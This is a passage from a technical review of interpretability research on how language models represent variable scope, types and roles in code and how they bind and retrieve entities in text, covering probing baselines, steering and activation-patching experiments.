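The last ingredient is a baseline, which shows how far one can get without the model's activations. Troshin and Chirkova's baseline for scope always answers that the variable is in scope, which is easy to beat. A stronger one would count braces. A print statement with fewer open braces around it than the declaration must be outside the variable's scope, so a probe could get many cases right from nesting depth alone. It would fail on code like this, where the depth is the same in both places but `y` is not visible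 in the second block:

```java
if (a) { int y = 1; }
if (b) { System.out.println(y); }
```

The published error rates combine both kinds of case. Troshin and Chirkova also hid parts of the code to see what the probes depended on. For PLBART, hiding punctuation lowered probe performance the most, while hiding keywords or renaming identifiers made little difference. Java marks scopes with braces, so punctuation should matter if the model tracks scope, but also if the probe only reads nesting depth.

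*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) covers a different subject but shows how much a strong baseline can explain. It tests whether a probe can tell which of an agent's actions depend on which earlier ones. Scores are AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A baseline using only five numbers that describe the positions of the two actions scored 0.792. Adding tool names and overlapping text raised this to 0.830, and the probe on Qwen3-32B's activations scored only 0.039 higher. Without the baselines, the probe's score would have looked like much stronger evidence of internal structure.

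A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, trained an identical probe on random labels and subtracted its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference, called selectivity, is close to zero if the probe does no better on real labels than on random ones.

### Why the token position matters

A model that generates text processes it from left to right, so a probe on one token's activations can't use the tokens that come after it. In the line `total = total + price`, for example, the activations at the first `total` are the same whether the line goes on to add a price, add 1 or reset the variable to zero. A probe at that token can predict what the line will do only from earlier code.

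To measure how much this matters, Vasson and colleagues edited programs so that a variable no longer had the same role, then checked how often a probe for that role scored the original program higher than the edited one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The ranges below cover five models at one layer each, with a separate probe for each position.

| Where the probe reads | Pairs ranked correctly |
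|---|---|
| The variable's name in the statement | 49.5–59.4% |
| The end of the statement | 79.0–91.5% |
| An extra mention of the variable, inserted afterwards | 85.6–92.0% |

Someone who had read only the activations at the variable's name would have concluded that the models barely registered the edits. Adding an extra mention of the variable gave the best results, but it changes the program. The scores from activations at the end of the statement show that much of the information is also present without that addition.

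The same applies to scope. In the broken `g` from the first section, a probe has to read activations from after the assignment `rate = 5`, because that line makes `rate` local. Most of the models that Troshin and Chirkova tested read code in both directions and do not have this limit. CodeGPT2, which reads only from left to right, did worse than the others at detecting variables that had been swapped for the wrong one.

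Small technical errors can also put a probe in the wrong place. Gorgone and Carcassi read activations at a special marker where the model fills in missing code. In their first runs on CodeLlama, the software split this marker into four ordinary tokens. Accuracy improved after they fixed the error.

### Variable types across programming languages

North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) asked in *Beyond Syntax* whether models represent variables the same way in different programming languages. Their probes test only a variable's declared type, such as `int`, although they present the work as a study of variable declaration and function scope. They list function scope as future work.

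Researchers generated short programs in Python, Java and Go and looked for attention heads that link each variable's name to the word for its type. All three models they tested had heads that did this in every program. They then trained probes to predict the type from the residual stream at the name, and tested each probe on all three languages. They also set the output of these heads to zero and retested the probes.

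| Model | Same language | Other languages | Same language, heads off | Other languages, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 95–100% | 40–85% | 20–75% |
| GPT-J 6B | 100% | 95–100% | 30–95% | 25–60% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 100% | 72–99% | 44–98% | 28–56% |

A probe trained on Python usually works on Java, where the type comes before the name instead of after it, so the models seem to store the type in a similar form in both languages. The drop in accuracy after ablation indicates that the heads supply much of what the probes read, but part of the drop may occur because zeroing a head produces activations unlike any the probe saw in training. North and colleagues measured only the probes' accuracy, not whether the models wrote worse code. They report no text-only or random-label baseline, although a declaration has the type beside the name, so copying a nearby word is enough to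 succeed.

Gorgone and Carcassi set a harder task, in which the model has to complete the name of a function:

```python
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The answer is `f_a`, because `n` is a number and `len` needs something like a list. To determine the type of `n` in the last line, the model has to connect it with the assignment on the line above. The team generated 90,000 programs like this in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations, and Python without them. They trained linear probes on SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion).

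In Python without annotations, the probes recovered the argument's type almost perfectly, with selectivity of 85 points for SantaCoder and 84 for CodeLlama, out of a possible 87.5. They could barely identify the correct function, with selectivity of only 4 and 12 points out of 50. In Java, where each function states its parameter's type, those scores rose to 47 and 50. Both models therefore linked the argument to its value, but without annotations the probes found little evidence that the models had also inferred what each function accepts. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the information may still have been present.

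When Gorgone and Carcassi gave variables names that stated a wrong type, the probes' selectivity for the argument's type in unannotated Python fell from 85 to 76 points for SantaCoder and from 84 to 61 for CodeLlama. The probes were trained on programs with random names, so they had not learned to rely on type words in names. A type word in a name probably affects the same part of the representation as the variable's real type. This effect on the model's activations resembles the behavioural results on misleading names.

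### What a variable does in a program

The largest of these studies, by Vasson and colleagues, is about what variables are used for. It uses eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi, who studied the psychology of programming, had defined for human programmers.

| Role | What the variable does |
|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps the value it starts with |
| Stepper | Moves through a predictable series, like a loop counter |
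| Walker | Moves through a data structure |
| Follower | Follows another variable, for example by keeping its previous value |
| Most-recent holder | Keeps the newest item in a series, such as the last line read from a file |
| Most-wanted holder | Keeps the best candidate found up to that point, such as the smallest number |
| Gatherer | Accumulates values, like a running total |
| One-way flag | Has two possible values and changes at most once |
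| Container | Stores elements that the program can add or remove |
| Organizer | Only reorders its elements |
| Temporary | Holds data briefly |

They wrote rules that assign these roles by analysing a program's syntax, control flow and data flow, and applied them to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. The rules gave a role to about half of the files' roughly 3.5 million variables. To check the rules, a human annotator labelled 660 variables without seeing the automatic labels. Of the roles the rules assigned to this sample, 85.5 percent were correct, but the rules identified only 67.8 percent of the roles that the annotator did. The most-recent holder label was the least reliable.

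A probe could succeed on such data by using variable names, since loop counters are often called `i`. To make this harder, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that had a role with one that did not, in the same language, declared in the same way and with similar surroundings where possible. They tested linear probes on 4,238 pairs with five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, and averaged the results over four layers. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.913 for all five models.

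Variable names account for little of this result. Giving both variables in a pair a neutral name lowered the AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887 on that sample. On the same renamed programs, a classifier given the code's text up to the same point reached 0.723, and one given only the variable's name scored 0.492, no better than guessing. The renaming left comments and other identifiers unchanged, so it removed only one of the possible verbal cues.

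The probes did less well when an edit removed the role itself. For example, a loop can keep the smallest number with `if x < min: min = x`. Deleting the condition leaves `min` with the last number instead, although nearly all the code looks the same. Vasson and colleagues made 1,698 edits that removed a role, and used language models to review them. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81.3 to 87.7 percent of pairs, compared with 75 percent for the classifier that read the text.

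However, the probes still classified 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables as having the role, because the scores moved in the right direction but usually not past the cut-off fixed beforehand. This suggests that the probes rely only partly on what the variable does, and partly on features that tend to accompany a role, such as a loop with a comparison in it. Performance also varied by language, with an AUROC for steppers of 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript. The average of 0.91 is therefore a poor guide to how a probe will do on a particular piece of code.

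### Facts that spread through a program

Some properties of a variable depend on code far from where the program reads it. The group dmodel, which applies interpretability methods to program analysis, studied nullability, or whether a variable may hold an empty value such as Python's `None`. The relevant code may be on the previous line, as when `x = None` comes just before a use of `x`. But when a function uses the result of another function that sometimes returns `None`, a reader has to follow the value through the call.

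dmodel took models of various sizes, at various points in their training, and had them complete 15 small programs. Judging by the completions, the models learned to handle nullability within a local scope, well enough to satisfy many of a Python type checker's requirements, before they learned to follow it across a program. dmodel then trained a probe to tell whether a variable might be empty at the point where the program reads it, and found that models develop an internal representation of this as they get larger and train for longer.

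Success on local connections is therefore weak evidence of success on longer ones, and the same is probably true of name resolution. A model may be able to link `rate` to a parameter on the previous line long before it can link the name to a definition outside two enclosing functions. Fifteen programs are too few to show how general the pattern is, and nullability concerns what a variable may hold, not which variable a name refers to.

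### A more critical study from 2024

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) reached a much more negative conclusion in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*. They examined models of 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 3,000 Python functions. They found that the models represented relations among identifiers fairly well but did poorly on relations between identifiers and syntax, such as keywords. They suggested that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers on code.

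One study grouped the activations of token pairs into clusters, without training a classifier, and checked whether each cluster matched one kind of relation. For two identifiers, either one value comes directly from the other, one is computed from the other, or they are unrelated. In the last layer of eight models, the method recognised 84 to 94 percent of related pairs but only 57 to 71 percent of unrelated ones, so it often treated unrelated identifiers as connected. This is a serious weakness for scope, because two variables called `rate` in different functions are also unrelated. The results don't show whether pairs with the same name were especially difficult.

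The other main test measured how well the method predicted the distance between a keyword and an identifier in the syntax tree. After `def`, a function's name is at distance 2, an ordinary parameter at distance 3 and a parameter with a default value at distance 4. These distances matter for scope, since `def f(rate)` introduces a new variable only because `rate` is a parameter there. The method was right for 55 to 73 percent of the pairs at distance 3 and 51 to 65 percent at distance 4. These scores are well above the 20 percent expected from random guessing among the five possible distances, so the activations encode this information partly but not reliably.

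Anand and colleagues also criticised earlier work on attention for often ignoring attention weights below 0.3, which discards more than 99.5 percent of them. With a threshold of 0.05, the best heads covered about half of the data-flow relations and 30 to 40 percent of the syntactic ones. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones, even though they were better at writing code.

Some of these findings probably reflect the method. The published accuracies for pairs of tokens are mainly from the last layer, where a model is preparing its next output, while Troshin and Chirkova usually found the most information about scope and data flow in the middle layers. Anand and colleagues' method usually needed about twice as many clusters as labels, and they argue from this that models store relations in a form that linear probes miss. For data flow, though, five of the eight models needed only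 three or four clusters for three labels. Troshin and Chirkova's results give the argument some independent support, because a small neural network predicted data flow much better than a linear classifier did.

The later results make a fundamental limitation unlikely. Gorgone and Carcassi could read an argument's type almost perfectly from a model with 7 billion parameters, and Vasson and colleagues found similar performance in models with 2 and 12 billion. Zhai and colleagues also proved that a transformer with suitable weights can represent scopes. But none of these studies repeats the test on unrelated identifiers with a current model, so that part of the criticism has not been answered.

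### Information that a model has but does not use

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) treats probing mainly as a way to locate information, not to show what causes a model's output. Locating information may be enough to flag likely errors, but an account of how a model resolves names also has to identify which information the model uses.

Vasson and colleagues used steering to test this for variable roles. They chose the features that best matched each role using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. They then added or removed these features while Gemma models solved short Python problems. In Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature produced the missing role in at most 19 percent of the programs where it could have appeared.

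Removing features had larger effects but usually broke the program:

| Model | Cases tested | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

Random features did about as well at changing a variable's role while keeping the program passing its tests. Single features also predicted roles less accurately than the full probes, so they may have been the wrong thing to steer. But no steering was usually the best setting in a separate comparison that included the probes' own directions and required the programs to stay correct. Roles are easy to read from these models' activations, but there is still no good evidence that the directions found so far control them.

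Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared what a probe can read from a model's activations with what the model can use. They generated 24,300 short Python programs with single-digit answers. At each layer, they used a linear probe to try to read the answer from the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. They also copied that vector into a second run that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer from it.

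In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the right digit an average of 10.7 layers before the model's own layers could produce it, a gap of about 38 percent of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap was between 24 and 42 percent. A probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right by chance in an early layer, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct answers in two or three layers in a row. The second run is also unusual for the model. In the original run, later layers can still attend to the code, so a vector that is not enough alone may be useful there.

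As the depth of nested function calls increased from one to three, the layer at which the probe found the answer stayed about the same. But the share of programs in which the answer became usable by the model fell from about 79 to 40 percent, and the share in which it also survived to the output fell from 61.1 to 2.5 percent. The probe results alone would have shown almost none of this decline.

In some of the failures, the answer was readable at an early layer but never became usable. When Chen and colleagues copied the early vector into one of the last few layers, the model gave the correct answer in 22 to 38 percent of these cases. The vector held information that could support the right output, but the model had not used it that way. These results concern the value a program produces, but the same could happen with scope. A model might correctly represent that `rate` refers to the top-level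 variable and still answer with the parameter's value.

### Which of these probes test scope

Only one of the probes asks directly whether a variable is visible at a given point, and it does so without shadowing.

| Study | What the probe or clustering reads | Relation to scope |
|---|---|---|
| Troshin and Chirkova, declared variables | Whether a variable is visible | Direct test, but no competing definitions |
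| Troshin and Chirkova and Anand and colleagues, data flow | Whether one identifier's value comes from another | Includes links between uses and definitions, not tested separately for shared names |
| North and colleagues | The type in a declaration | None needed, since the type is beside the name |
| Gorgone and Carcassi | The type of an argument | Requires a link to one earlier definition |
| Vasson and colleagues | The role of a variable | Depends on following one variable through its updates |
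| dmodel | Whether a variable may be empty | Follows values, sometimes between functions |
| Chen and colleagues | The program's answer | Concerns the value only |

A probe for name resolution could use the closure pair from the previous section, in which `g` is either inside `f` or after it. The label would be the definition that `rate` refers to in `return rate`, either line 1 or the parameter of `f`. The pair already exposes the two shortcuts based on position, but a probe could still tell the two programs apart by indentation alone, because `g` is indented only when it is inside `f`. The test therefore also needs programs in which `g` is inside a third function that comes after `f` and has no `rate` of its own. In those programs, `g` is indented, but `rate` refers to line 1.

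The same pair of programs can also show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. One would copy the vector at `rate` in `return rate` from the program where `g` is inside `f`, which prints 10, into the program where `g` comes after `f`, which prints 3. The number 10 appears only on the last line of both programs, so the copied vector cannot contain it. If the model's answer changes from 3 to 10, the vector must carry information that leads the model to the parameter. If the answer stays at 3, the model may have resolved the name at a later token, and one would have to repeat the test there.

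## How models tag things that belong together

Most research on binding inside language models uses short texts about people and objects instead of code. These studies test entity binding, which means linking items that a text mentions together, such as a person and the country where they live. Like a variable and its value, the two belong together only in that text, so a model can't recall the link from training and has to represent it in its activations.

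*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that a model adds a shared tag, called a binding ID, to the representations of two items that belong together. When a question mentions one item, the model retrieves the other by its matching tag. Most later work builds on this account.

### Content plus a tag

In their main task, a text might state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. The people are the entities and the countries are the attributes. If the pairs are numbered from zero, Alice and France are pair 0, and Bob and Thailand are pair 1. According to the account, each activation is the sum of two vectors:

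- activation at entity *e* of pair *k*: Γ_E(*e*, *k*) = f_E(*e*) + b_E(*k*)
- activation at attribute *a* of pair *k*: Γ_A(*a*, *k*) = f_A(*a*) + b_A(*k*)

The *f* part is the content, such as "Alice" or "France", and the *b* part is the tag. Entities and attributes have separate tags, and an entity tag matches the attribute tag with the same *k*. Tags don't depend on the content, so the first person in any such text gets b_E(0).

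The difference between two tags is easy to estimate, even though nobody can read a tag directly. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activation at the second country over 500 sampled texts and subtracted the average at the first country. Because the countries vary at random, their content cancels out, leaving the difference between the tags, Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0). The same procedure on the names gives Δ_E(1).

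### One text, three interventions

A model could also get the right answer without tags. It might match the first person with the first country by their order in the text. Or the activation at each country might directly store the name of the person who lives there. Three interventions on the text about Alice and Bob distinguish these possibilities. The first intervention also uses a text in which Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Japan. The table shows the predicted answer when the question is about Alice.

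| Intervention | Matching tags | Place in the text | Stored name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation at Italy over the one at France | Rome | Rome | No clear answer |
| Exchange the apparent positions of France and Thailand | Paris | Bangkok | Paris |
| Exchange the tags of France and Thailand | Bangkok | Paris | Paris |

In the last row, one adds Δ_A(1) to the activation at France and subtracts it from the one at Thailand:

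- France: f_A(France) + b_A(0) + Δ_A(1) = f_A(France) + b_A(1)
- Thailand: f_A(Thailand) + b_A(1) − Δ_A(1) = f_A(Thailand) + b_A(0)

Alice still has tag 0, which now matches Thailand, so the tag account predicts Bangkok. If the model matched people to countries by position, the answer would still be Paris, because neither country has moved. The answer would also be Paris if the activations stored names, because Δ_A(1) is an average over many texts and doesn't contain any particular person's name.

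The results on LLaMA 30B fit the tag account in all three cases. Copied activations brought the new country with them. Exchanging positions had almost no effect for people and a small one for countries, which Feng and Steinhardt attribute to a general preference for whatever comes later in the text. Exchanging tags reversed the answers:

| What changed | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
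|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| Tags of the countries exchanged | 0% | 3% |
| Tags of the people exchanged | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchanged | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length, both exchanged | 97% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that fit the original text. The score compares only the two answers the text makes possible, so choosing at random would give about 50 percent. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of tags restores the original matches, and the model gave the original answers again.

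### How widely the same tags work

Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern in every sufficiently large model of two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and the interventions worked better in larger models. The exchanged pairing also carried over into further reasoning. In a harder task, the question also gives the favourite colour of the person living in each city, such as tan for Paris, then asks for a named person's favourite colour. LLaMA 65B answered 73 to 79 percent of these questions correctly. Exchanging one set of tags lowered this to between 24 and 28 percent, and exchanging both sets brought it back to between 71 and 77 percent.

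The model seems to use a continuous region of its activation space for tags, rather than a fixed set of separate symbols. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added new vectors made by combining known tag differences in various proportions. Accuracy recovered if the new vectors were far enough apart, even for combinations well outside the range of the original tags, but the model confused the two pairs when the vectors were close together. Vectors in random directions did not work as tags.

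Tags from one task also work in another. To test this, the researchers erased the tags in texts with three people and three countries, then added differences between tags estimated from other kinds of text. Guessing would give 33 percent accuracy.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same task | 88% |
| All the people listed first, then all the countries | 87% |
| People and foods they like | 80% |
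| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and one-sentence biographies | 47% |
| No tags | 30% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

The second row shows that the tags don't depend on the person and the country being next to each other, since they are separated there. The low score for biographies is harder to interpret because biographies are many tokens long and the method adds tags at a single point.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave Tulu 13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a list of labelled options, such as `C: Negative` and `A: Positive`, followed by a film review to classify. A second version swapped the two labels, so its first line was `A: Negative`. Copying the activations at the end of "Negative" and at the next token from one version to the other was enough to switch the model's answer almost every time. This would have changed nothing if the activations held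 only the word and the tag of the first line, so they must have stored the label itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A line such as `rate = 3` arguably looks more like a labelled option than like a sentence about Alice, so it isn't safe to assume that models use tags for assignments.

The method also cannot show how the model works out which items to pair. The researchers froze the activations at later tokens to isolate each intervention, so their experiments show only how the model stores a pairing. Working out the pairs is trivial in their texts but is most of the problem in code.

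### A label or a place in the list

The formula doesn't specify what a tag stands for. In all of these texts, the first entity goes with the first attribute and the second with the second, so b(0) might mean "these belong together" or only "first". Exchanging positions doesn't distinguish between these two meanings. It shows that the model doesn't use an activation's position when it answers, but the model may have already recorded the order in the tag while reading the text.

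Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found strong evidence of such a record. Their texts described seven objects in seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z and the stone in Box M. They collected activations at the box name in the question and looked for the directions along which these activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one of these directions followed the order in which the text introduced the boxes.

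Steering along this direction changed the answer step by step. In one example, the question was about Box Z, which held the coffee. The model answered with the stone after one step and the map after two. The third step should have led to the coat but gave the map again, and the next three gave the string, the watch and the meat, as expected. Dai and colleagues attribute the occasional repeats and skips to each item occupying a stretch of the direction rather than a single point. They got similar results with Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

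The direction could simply count tokens, since later boxes are also further into the text. The team tested this in several ways:

- Filler words at the start of the text, such as "I will find out that", moved every box further along but hardly affected its value on the direction.
- When the team built texts in which boxes had the same token position but a different order, the direction still separated them.
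- A string of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair meant that the position where the second box used to be now held an "ah". One step along the direction still led to the second object.

The direction tracks the order of the items even when there is nothing to bind. In another set of texts, an apple is in one place and Box E is somewhere else, with no relation between them. The values for objects and boxes were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the texts with real pairs. Dai and colleagues conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and that the model uses this order to bind items.

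For simple lists, then, a tag seems to be something like "second", which doesn't depend on the exact position in the text but isn't much more abstract than that. The evidence is incomplete because the team measured activations only in the question, not where the model first reads each pair, and did not directly observe how the order direction relates to Feng and Steinhardt's tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers 9 models and 10 tasks, found that in longer lists, positional information is reliable for items near the beginning or end but diffuse in the middle, where models rely more on other ways of retrieving an item.

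### From a list to a grid

A single order number is not enough when each entity has several attributes. Suppose a text says where Sean and Jose were born and where each of them lives now. If Jose lives in Berlin, the model has to link "Berlin" to both Jose and the relation "lives in". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts like this in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Each text has three entities and four relations, for a total of twelve attributes. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the texts as short stories to make the wording less uniform.

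They numbered the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them, then gave each attribute the numbers of its entity and its relation. If birth comes first, Berlin is at (2, 2), because Jose is the second person and residence is the second relation. They then fitted a linear model to predict both numbers from the layer 15 activation at the attribute's token. Two to five directions were enough for an almost perfect fit. Plotted on the two main directions, the activations form a rough grid, with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

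The team tested whether the models use this grid by asking questions in the form of analogies, such as "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city Sean lives in. The model has to take the relation from the example and the person from the question. The main experiment moved an attribute's activation across 10,000 points of the plane and recorded the model's score for the correct answer. The score for an attribute was highest inside its own cell and fell smoothly outside it. In a second experiment, large changes to the activations along the grid's directions sharply lowered accuracy, while changes along random directions had little effect.

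A third experiment steered the question instead of the text. Increasing the relation number at the example answer, Perm, by one lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of Jose's next attribute. This is expected if the model finds the answer by combining a row and a column.

The grid gives some evidence that tags can encode more than position in a list. In one test, the team changed the order of the attributes for the second and third person, so that Jose's current city might come before his birthplace. If the relation number only counted attributes within each person's part of the text, Berlin would move to the first column. But a linear model fitted on the shuffled texts predicted the original numbers in the ordinary texts, and vice versa, with an R² of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect fit. Across 13 other patterns of entities and relations, R² was about 0.95.

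However, the printed examples for each subject always introduce the relations in the same order, such as birthplace first and current city second. The relation number may therefore partly reflect the meaning of "born in" rather than when the text first mentioned it. The team also found that attributes with similar relations, such as two jobs that someone hates, had similar coordinates, which suggests the same thing. The column is more than a count of words or items under either explanation, but it is an arbitrary label that a model assigns as it reads only if it reflects the order of first mention.

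The grid's position also changes with the subject of the text. Directions fitted on texts about cities did not always work on texts about jobs or products. Dai and colleagues largely corrected this by shifting the activations, which they take as a sign of a shared structure. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, so the correction already contained information about which cell an attribute belonged to, which may explain some of the improvement.

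Sentences that vary order and meaning independently give better evidence against pure order. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses families of four sentences in which, for example, a doctor either treats someone or receives treatment, and is mentioned either first or second, so order alone does not help to predict the role. Linear probes on the residual streams of three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters still identified the role almost perfectly, including for pairs of people that were not in the training data. The models must therefore represent who did what separately from who was mentioned first. But steering along the direction fitted for the role changed which person the model linked to that role no more than steering along control directions did. It is still unclear which part of this information the models use for binding.

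### Two variables called `rate`

Everything so far comes from ordinary text. In code, two variables with the same name in different scopes would need different tags, because their content is identical:

```python
rate = 3
def f():
    rate = 8
    return rate
def g():
    return rate
print(g())
```

This code prints 3. On the tag account, `rate` and 3 on line 1 would share one tag, while `rate` and 8 on line 3 would share another. Tags that only mean "first" and "second" would be enough to distinguish the two variables.

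The `rate` inside `g` is the difficult case. In the text about Alice and Bob, each name occurs once before the question, so its spelling is enough to find its tag. Here the spelling matches two tags, and only the scope rules determine which is correct. Binding IDs could describe how a model stores the result of name resolution, but they don't explain how it resolves the name.

The grid comes closer to what code requires. Its rows could stand for functions and its columns for variable names, so that `rate` in one function and `rate` in another share a column but not a row, just as Sean and Jose each have a birthplace. But `g` has no `rate` of its own, so Python looks for one in the enclosing scope. The texts about Sean and Jose involve no such lookup, because a person with no stated birthplace doesn't get one from someone else.

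One of Feng and Steinhardt's additional tests repeats a name. Its texts bind three terms, so one Carol might be from Italy and like arts while another is from Japan and likes hunting. The model correctly answered every question that gave Carol's country, and exchanging one set of tags switched every answer. This shows that a repeated name is not an obstacle in itself, but the questions include the country, whereas `return rate` doesn't specify a scope.

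No published study seems to have tested whether same-named variables in different scopes get different tags. A researcher could test this with the program above by estimating the difference between the activations at 8 and at 3 over many versions with other names and numbers, then using that difference to swap the two tags. If the model relies on tags, its answer for `g()` should change from 3 to 8.

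A second version, with `rate = 3` moved below both functions, could show whether the tags represent scope or order. It still prints 3, but the inner definition now comes first. The test would add the same vector to the activation at 3 and subtract it from the one at 8. If the vector represents the step from the outer to the inner variable, the exchange should work as before and the answer should become 8. If it represents the step from first to second, the edit would push the two further apart in their existing order, and the answer should stay 3. As with the probe for name resolution, the test would also need programs that rule out indentation as an explanation, here by putting both definitions inside functions.

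Indirect evidence from models trained on code is weak. Dai and colleagues found in 2024 that Float-7B, a model fine-tuned on code, has the same order direction as Llama 2 7B, and that steering changed its scores about twice as much. They suggest that training on code may strengthen this mechanism. But they tested Float-7B on the texts about boxes. They also steered it with a scaling factor of 5 and Llama 2 with a factor of 3, which could explain much of the difference.

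Code might also encourage solutions other than tagging. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on pairs of arbitrary tokens. Exchanging tags switched the answer every time when any token could be an entity or an attribute, but only 44 percent of the time when each token had a single role throughout training. Code partly resembles the second case, since a number is never a variable name, though a large model's training data is far more varied than the data in this experiment.

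Zhao and Du (2026) ran the nearest experiment on programs in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. They generated 1,000 random programs with variables named *a* to *z* and recorded the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wherever a program refers to a variable. They trained a probe to predict the letter, kept the 30 dimensions it relied on most, and plotted the activations. Each letter formed its own cluster regardless of the surrounding code, which Zhao and Du interpret as a subspace for variable binding. But the activations come from the token that spells the letter, so the spelling alone could produce these clusters. The probe also classifies by letter, so if two functions each had their own `v`, it would have to put both variables in the same class.

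## How models retrieve a bound item: position, name or pointer

Tags and order numbers describe how a model stores a pairing, but to answer a question, the model also has to find the right pair. It could find it by position (the second pair in the text), by name (the pair that contains the name in the question), or by pointer (a particular word that an earlier step picked out). All three methods give the same answer on ordinary text, so researchers construct unusual pairs of inputs to tell them apart. The evidence comes almost entirely from lists of entities and short stories. The task closest to code uses Python dictionaries and has no nested scopes.

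### A circuit for finding what is in a box

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that is enough to do a task. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for one in Llama 7B. Each of their texts puts seven objects in seven labelled boxes and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". They worked backwards from the answer, finding first the attention heads with the largest direct effect on it, then the heads that feed those, and so on. This gave 72 heads in four groups, listed here in the order information passes through them.

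| Group | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | The box's label in the list | Collect information from that part of the text |
| Position detectors | The label in the question | Pick up the place of the right object |
| Position transmitters | The last token | Bring that place to the end of the text |
| Value fetchers | The last token | Attend to the object at that place and copy it |

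To find out what each group carries, the team copied the heads' outputs from one text into another. Suppose the first text lists a document, a pot and a cross, and asks about the first box. The second lists a book, a cup and a computer, and asks about the third. If the copied outputs carry the object, the answer to the first text becomes "computer". If they carry its position, the answer becomes "cross", the third object in the first text. About 70 percent of the heads in the two middle groups carried the position. The value fetchers carried the object. The team could not establish what the structure readers contribute and named them after the tokens they attend to.

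The 72 heads answered 66 percent of the questions correctly with the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages, the same as the whole model. Guessing among the seven objects would give 14 percent. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82 percent, and the same 72 heads alone reached 72 and 73 percent in them. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original made the original as accurate as the fine-tuned one. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly strengthened an existing circuit, although it also added heads.

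In 2024, Dai and colleagues found larger steering effects in FLoat 7B, one of these two versions. That model's extra training was on arithmetic, not code, so those effects are not evidence about training on code.

A circuit that matches the whole model's accuracy can still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for a separate circuit in Qwen2.5 7B for each place in a list of boxes. The circuit for the first place reproduced 93 percent of the model's preference for the right answer on questions about that place, but only 27 percent on questions about the eighth. They also found a single circuit using a mixture of box questions and additions, and it worked well on both, even though the circuit for additions alone was useless on box questions. The 72 heads may likewise include different mechanisms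 for different places in the list.

### Pointers and addresses

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general pattern called a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. It stores one copy, the address, beside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. It moves the other copy, the pointer, to a later token. In an attention head, the pointer contributes to the query W_Q *x*ᵢ and the address to the key W_K *x*ⱼ. When they match, the attention score is high and the head copies the payload to the later token. This suits a model that reads from left to right, because it can store addresses beside facts before it reaches the question that determines which facts it needs.

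In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to the account, Llama 3 70B answers with two lookbacks. The first uses the order numbers of Carla and the cup to find the matching drink, and returns that drink's order number, "second". The second uses this number to fetch the word "coffee".

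The evidence for the second step comes from a story in which Carla acts first and her drink is tea. The team copied the vector at the last token from this story into the original one:

- After layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so the vector already held the word.
- Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is not the right answer to either question. At this depth the vector held something like "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

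The experiments used 80 pairs of stories, all of which the model could already answer questions about. Each story had only two characters, so the results show that the model uses order but not how well this works in longer texts.

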